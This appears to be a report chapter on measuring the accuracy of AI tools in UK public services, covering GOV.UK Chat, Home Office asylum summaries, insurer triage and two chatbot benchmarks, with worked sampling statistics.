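Outside evaluators may also lose access to the tools they test. When Vals AI found a fault in one question late in the study, it could not run a corrected version because the vendors had already revoked its access. A government department or law firm that buys a product can avoid this by writing continued test access and notice of model changes into its contract.

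A repeat test also needs enough questions to detect a change. If a product's hallucination rate fell from 17% to 10%, the difference between two separate samples of 200 questions would be about two standard errors, which is barely enough to distinguish the versions. Using the same private questions for both versions usually gives a more precise comparison. The operator should save the old answers so that lawyers can grade both sets together without knowing which version wrote each answer.

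## Evidence from live public services and outside checks

Once a service is running, its operator can grade answers to questions from real users. New questions arrive every day, so the operator has to decide how many answers to check, how to choose them, and whether the purpose is to measure the error rate or to stop individual errors.

### How the government tests GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service judges Chat by six criteria, and each new version has to do better on at least one without doing worse on the others. The failures in the table are invented examples based on the childcare question.

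| Criterion | What it requires | An answer that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Follows the retrieved GOV.UK pages | States a rule from the model's memory |
| Relevance and answer rate | Addresses the question, and handles out-of-scope questions properly | Declines a question that the guidance covers |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | Gives last year's minimum earnings |
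| Factual completeness | Includes all necessary details | Omits the three-monthly confirmation |
| Reliability | Performs consistently | Says 30 hours today and 15 tomorrow |
| Reputational safety | Avoids inappropriate content | Recommends a political party |

Developers use automated tests to compare versions of Chat. According to DSIT's official transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, they keep a private set of user questions paired with ideal answers, and a model grader scores new answers for factual precision, factual recall, relevance and groundedness. Their evaluation software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, tests one component at a time, so if Chat fails the childcare question, developers can find out whether the search missed the right page or the system mistook the question for a request for advice. The software can use Amazon's Nova models to grade answers written by Anthropic's Claude,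 which should reduce self-preference.

Experts, including content designers and specialists from other departments, also read conversation logs. The AI Security Institute and another government team try to provoke harmful answers. Automated monitoring of live conversations flags possible problems for people to review.

During the two pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick Chat into an inappropriate answer, and the safeguards stopped all of them. By the rule for rare errors given earlier, similar attempts would succeed less than about 0.6% of the time, though the pilots are weaker evidence about new kinds of attack.

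### What the 90% figure leaves out

In March 2026, the Government Digital Service reported that Chat's accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, and that Chat answered 88% of questions within its scope. Some users of the web pilot had received no answer because of how they phrased a question, so the team changed Chat so that it asks for clarification.

The accuracy and answer rates need to be read together. If the 90% covers only questions that Chat answered, then out of 1,000 in-scope questions, 792 get an accurate answer, 88 get an inaccurate one and 120 get none. If Chat also declined the 80 questions it was least sure of, and would have got half of them wrong, accuracy would rise to 94%, but 40 fewer questions would get an accurate answer. That might be worthwhile for questions about visas but not for questions about library cards.

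The improvement from 76% to 90% is probably real. Even if each figure came from only 200 answers, the 14-point difference would be nearly four times its standard error. A change in the test questions or the grading standard is more likely than chance to explain it, and the Government Digital Service does not say whether both stayed the same.

It also does not give the sample behind the 90%. The team scored 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand in the web pilot and reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the later app study, but the published results do not link the figure to either. The 95% interval would run from about 88% to 92% with 1,338 independent answers, and from 86% to 94% with 200. The first range would be slightly too narrow for the app study, because only 641 people took part and one person's questions often concern the same problem.

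The Government Digital Service says it used both experts and automated graders. The share of answers each graded could matter more than the sample size. If a model graded most of the answers and nobody corrected its scores, the bias could exceed the sampling error, as it did in the earlier benefits example. According to DSIT's October 2025 record, the team's performance estimates came from structured manual reviews, which is reassuring, but the 90% figure came later.

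The published figures also don't separate severe errors from ordinary ones. Many inaccurate answers were partial, but a partial answer can omit just a useful link, or it can omit a deadline and cause someone to lose a benefit. User ratings don't show how severe the errors were either, because a user who never learns about a missed deadline may be satisfied. In a follow-up survey, 73% of app users found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages probably come from the 45 survey responses listed among the research methods, in which case the 95% interval for usefulness is about 60% to 86%.

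All of these results predate the full launch. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, reports that Chat opened to everyone signed in to the app in May 2026, when the app had 563,000 registered users. The app study used TestFlight, Apple's system for testing unfinished apps, so it included no Android users. The new users may ask different questions, and the team intends to keep upgrading the underlying model. Either of these could change the accuracy figure.

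If a tenth of registered users opted in and asked questions at the rate seen in the app study, Chat would receive about 235,000 questions every four weeks. Another review of 1,338 answers would cover only 0.6% of that total but would be about as precise as the first. Live monitoring could not replace such a review because it sends reviewers answers that software flags as suspicious, which are not typical.

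### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, uses a language model to summarize interview transcripts for its caseworkers. Officials read these summaries rather than the public, but the evaluation problem is the same, and an omission could affect whether someone receives protection. A second tool searches for information about applicants' home countries and summarizes it.

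The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools. In the summarization pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. Across the 334 cases they logged, caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes faster than a comparison group. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups.

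That last result is weaker evidence than it appears because caseworkers never saw the summaries that the specialists had judged to be flawed. The pilot therefore cannot show what happens when caseworkers receive flawed summaries. The Home Office called the pilots small-scale and recommended continuous monitoring and a full evaluation after any wider launch.

The summarization tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. That October, Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, drawing on two ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom of information responses. The group reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that summaries receive no other quality assurance.

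Experts checked 203 summaries and failed 22% of them, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, and 30 of them failed, or 15% of the original sample. If the sample was random, the 95% confidence intervals for the failure rate are about 16% to 28% in the first review and 10% to 20% in the second.

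Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the experts used a different standard. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the Home Office's explanation of its marking form. A summary fails if the expert finds it unhelpful for getting to know the case or scores it 2 or below for factual consistency. Experts also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail.

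A summary that omitted an applicant's account of torture could therefore pass if the expert still found it useful and the rest matched the transcript. In the pilot, missing information was a reason for removal, so by that standard the live failure rate might be higher than 22%. It might also be lower, because some summaries may have failed for being unhelpful even though their facts were right. The figures are a good reason for concern, but they do not measure how much the tool's accuracy has changed.

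### The Home Office's position

The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions. In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (*Asylum*, 2026). Regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. A spokesperson later said that the department regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

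The duty to read everything is a safeguard, but how well it works depends on how carefully people read a transcript after seeing a summary. The 23 minutes saved in the pilot amounted to 32% of the time spent reviewing transcripts, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. Illingworth argues that summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the transcript. This is slightly overstated, since someone who already knows the outline of a case can read faster without skipping anything. Caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what influences them.

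The Home Office could test the safeguard directly by giving caseworkers transcripts from closed cases, along with summaries from which researchers had removed an important fact, and counting how often the caseworkers noticed the omission.

The country information tool appears to receive less scrutiny. Norris told Parliament in April that experts were still testing it. By August, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had ended, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. Turley also wrote that asylum seekers "are not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims, as Illingworth reports. Asylum seekers, who are best placed to spot a missing fact, therefore have no reason to ask for the summary.

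Outsiders have had little success getting more detail. The UK's information regulator ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026) that the department could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots. The independent inspector of borders and immigration may look into the tools. The inspector found in 2025 that the effectiveness and reliability of one of them "were varied", according to Bot Mutiny, and has since asked Open Rights Group for more information.

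### What 203 checks can establish

The 0.3% is an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. Illingworth multiplied the department's average of 17,515 cases a month by four to get about 70,000. If some of those cases had no summary, the experts checked a larger share.

The share matters much less than it seems to. With *n* random summaries out of *N* and a failure rate of *p*, the earlier formula for the standard error gains a final bracket:

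standard error = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* × (1 − *n*/*N*) )

That bracket is close to 1 unless the experts check a large part of the output. The table uses a failure rate of 22%.

| Summaries produced | Summaries checked | Share checked | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.3% | 17 points |
| 2,000 | 203 | 10% | 2.8 points |
| 70,000 | 203 | 0.3% | 2.9 points |
| 7,000,000 | 203 | 0.003% | 2.9 points |
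| 7,000,000 | 21,000 | 0.3% | 0.3 points |

So 203 random checks are enough to show that failures are common, and would be even if the Home Office had produced a hundred times as many summaries.

They are too few for most other purposes. Spread over four months, they come to about 51 a month, which gives each monthly failure rate a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so a rise from 15% to 25% could easily go unnoticed for some time. With ten summaries from applicants of one nationality, the standard error would be 13 points. The pilot was also too small to test fully for differences between groups, and the tool could be much worse for interviews conducted through certain interpreters without either set of checks revealing it.

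How experts choose which summaries to check matters as much as how many they check. Suppose half the summaries are of long interviews and fail 30% of the time, while the rest are of short interviews and fail 14% of the time. The true failure rate is 22%. If busy experts took four-fifths of their sample from short interviews, they would find a failure rate of about 17% on average. If they took four-fifths from long interviews, they would find about 27%. Open Rights Group describes the checks as "dip sampling", a term for spot checks that does not guarantee random selection.

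Sampling also gives individual applicants almost no protection. If 15% of 70,000 summaries were unfit for use, caseworkers received about 10,500 of them, and the experts caught 30. In the pilot, specialists tried to catch every unfit summary. Open Rights Group's complaint about the 0.3% is therefore a strong objection to the lack of protection, though a weak one to the measurement.

The Home Office also has an inbox where caseworkers can report faulty summaries. Illingworth says it received seven reports in four months, and reasonably treats this number as evidence of how caseworkers use the inbox rather than how often the summaries are faulty. An operator relying on complaints would have concluded that the tool almost never failed.

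### Sending doubtful answers to experts

Anterior, an American company, makes software that helps health insurers decide whether to approve a treatment. The software either approves the request or refers it for review. Anterior uses an automated grader to choose which cases experts see before an answer goes out. This evidence comes from the company itself, in Lovejoy's (2025) talk, *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale*.

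To apply one guideline, the software had to determine whether a patient had had a brain scan "suspicious" for multiple sclerosis. It found a scan consistent with the disease and answered yes. But the patient had already been diagnosed, and Lovejoy, a former doctor, explains that "suspicious" in this guideline means an unconfirmed case. A groundedness check would probably pass this answer, since the scan is in the records and the software described it correctly.

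Anterior's system handles each case in several steps.

1. The software produces an answer from the medical records and the guideline.
2. A model grader, a set of logical rules or both give the answer a confidence grade. They do this without a reference answer, so the grade is available immediately.
3. If confidence is high enough, the answer goes to the insurer.
4. If not, the case goes to a more expensive model, one of Anterior's clinicians or the insurer's own staff.
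5. Clinicians work through a queue that also takes into account the cost of the procedure, the risk of bias and past error rates. Their verdicts become reference answers for later tests and show how far to trust the grader.

Lovejoy explains the design with staffing figures. If a clinician can review 100 cases a day, checking half of 1,000 daily decisions takes five clinicians. Checking half of 10,000 takes 50, more people than the whole company employed. The argument is sound for catching errors, but measuring the error rate would not require 50 clinicians because, as with the asylum summaries, 500 random reviews are about as informative at either volume.

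An example shows why an operator needs both random and targeted reviews. Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers a day, 500 of them are wrong, and experts can read 500. Random reviews would catch about 25 of the wrong answers. If half of the 500 answers with the lowest confidence grades are wrong, reviewing those instead would catch 250. The other 250 wrong answers, which have higher confidence grades, would still reach users, and the experts would never see any of them without random reviews.

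The operator could instead review 450 doubtful answers and 50 random ones from the rest each day. If doubtful answers were wrong at the same rate, experts would catch about 226 errors a day. After 30 days, the operator could estimate from the 1,500 random reviews that about 2.9% of the answers the grader trusted were wrong, with a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 4%. It is worth catching about a tenth fewer errors to be able to estimate how many are missed.

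Lovejoy reports that automated and human reviews agreed 94% of the time, while human reviewers agreed with each other 95% of the time. He gives no sample size and does not explain how Anterior calculated agreement or selected the cases. If the cases came from the queue of doubtful ones, the 94% figure provides little evidence about the confident answers that went straight to insurers. High agreement would also be easy to achieve if most answers were correct. He says that fewer than ten clinical experts review tens of thousands of cases, but not over what period.

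GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, which leaves time for another automated check but not for review by a person. When an answer is doubtful, a service this fast could give a partial reply with a link or refer the user to an adviser. The Government Digital Service already allows partial answers and hopes eventually to hand users over to departments' support staff. Sending doubtful asylum summaries to an expert first would be much easier, because a caseworker can wait an hour.

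### Thousands of generated questions

Outside groups have tested general chatbots on the same kinds of question that GOV.UK Chat answers. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built a test called CitizenQuery-UK from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote 22,066 pairs of questions and expected answers in 16 areas such as benefits and childcare. To make the questions sound natural, the researchers based the style on posts from online forums, mainly Reddit. Each question belongs to an imaginary person with an age group, region, income, profession, level of education and skill with technology.

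An automated grader adapted from FActScore, the claim-checking method described earlier, scored answers from 11 models. The models performed comparably, and small ones often did about as well as large ones. They rarely declined to answer and tended to give long answers. The Open Data Institute, which led the project, describes the models as generally accurate but with a "long tail" of answers that were significantly wrong.

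Some of those answers could have cost people money. The institute gives these examples:

- gpt-oss-20b misdescribed who can get Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people raising a child whose parents have died. It restricted the payment to guardians of a child who had died.
- Llama 3.1 8B told a user that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order.
- Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. It also gave a small charity the usual Self Assessment deadline without asking what legal form the charity took, which determines the return it has to file and when.

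Only a very broad test is likely to find the mistake about Guardian's Allowance, because few people would think to include the question. CitizenQuery-UK covers 139 subtopics, with an average of about 160 questions each. That is enough to show when a model is weak on a whole subtopic, although each subtopic's questions come from only about 20 pages and so provide less information than 160 independent questions would.

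The design also has weaknesses. Three people twice checked a sample of 100 pairs, less than 0.5% of the total, while the researchers refined the prompts. Even if they had found no mistakes in a final random sample of 100, up to about 3% of the pairs, or 650, could be faulty. Some apparent errors in the long tail may therefore be faults in the expected answers. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that the expected answers will also become outdated as the rules change.

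The researchers found that accuracy fell when they made models answer more concisely. The Open Data Institute suggests that models asked to be brief do not prioritise official information. That may be right, but the way the test measures accuracy could also explain the drop. For example, a long answer might contain 20 claims, 18 of them supported, and a short one five claims, four of them supported. Factual precision drops from 90% to 80%, but the short answer has one error instead of two. An operator should count the errors per answer, as well as the share of correct claims, before telling a service to write longer answers.

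The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. The scores also cannot be compared with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, because Chat's assessors judge whole answers while the benchmark scores individual claims, and because a model relying on its general knowledge has a harder task than a service that first retrieves the right page.

### The same 22 questions every day

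For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on questions that matter to democracy.

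The chatbots gave reliable answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current or failed to account for changes to a policy or figure. They also attributed claims to sources inconsistently. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

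Daily testing makes these last errors visible, whereas a large benchmark run once would record only whether the answer was right that day. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on 5% of days, a single test has a 5% chance of catching the error, but 70 daily tests have a 97% chance of catching it at least once. Daily testing also shows how long a chatbot keeps giving an old figure after the official one changes, which matters when benefit rates rise on a fixed date each year.

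Ten weeks of daily testing produces about 1,540 answers per chatbot, but these cover only 22 different questions. With the variances used earlier for a service that is 90% accurate, asking each question 70 times instead of once would reduce the standard error only from 6.4 points to 5.7. Full Fact's results are therefore strong evidence that these failures occur, but weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong on public questions in general.

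Marking by hand lets Full Fact judge qualities that a claim-checker handles badly, such as whether an answer includes a warning that its information may be out of date, but it is expensive to repeat. An operator that wanted daily tests could have software compare each answer with the previous day's and send a person only those whose meaning had changed. A person would still need to recheck the unchanged answers whenever a rule changed, because the new rule could have made them wrong.

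Both tests found chatbots giving rules for one part of the UK to people who might live in another. Qwen did this in its advice about the maternity grant, and Full Fact found several models treating one nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. One test used generated questions and automated scoring, while the other had fact-checkers mark the answers, so a quirk of either method is unlikely to explain the pattern.
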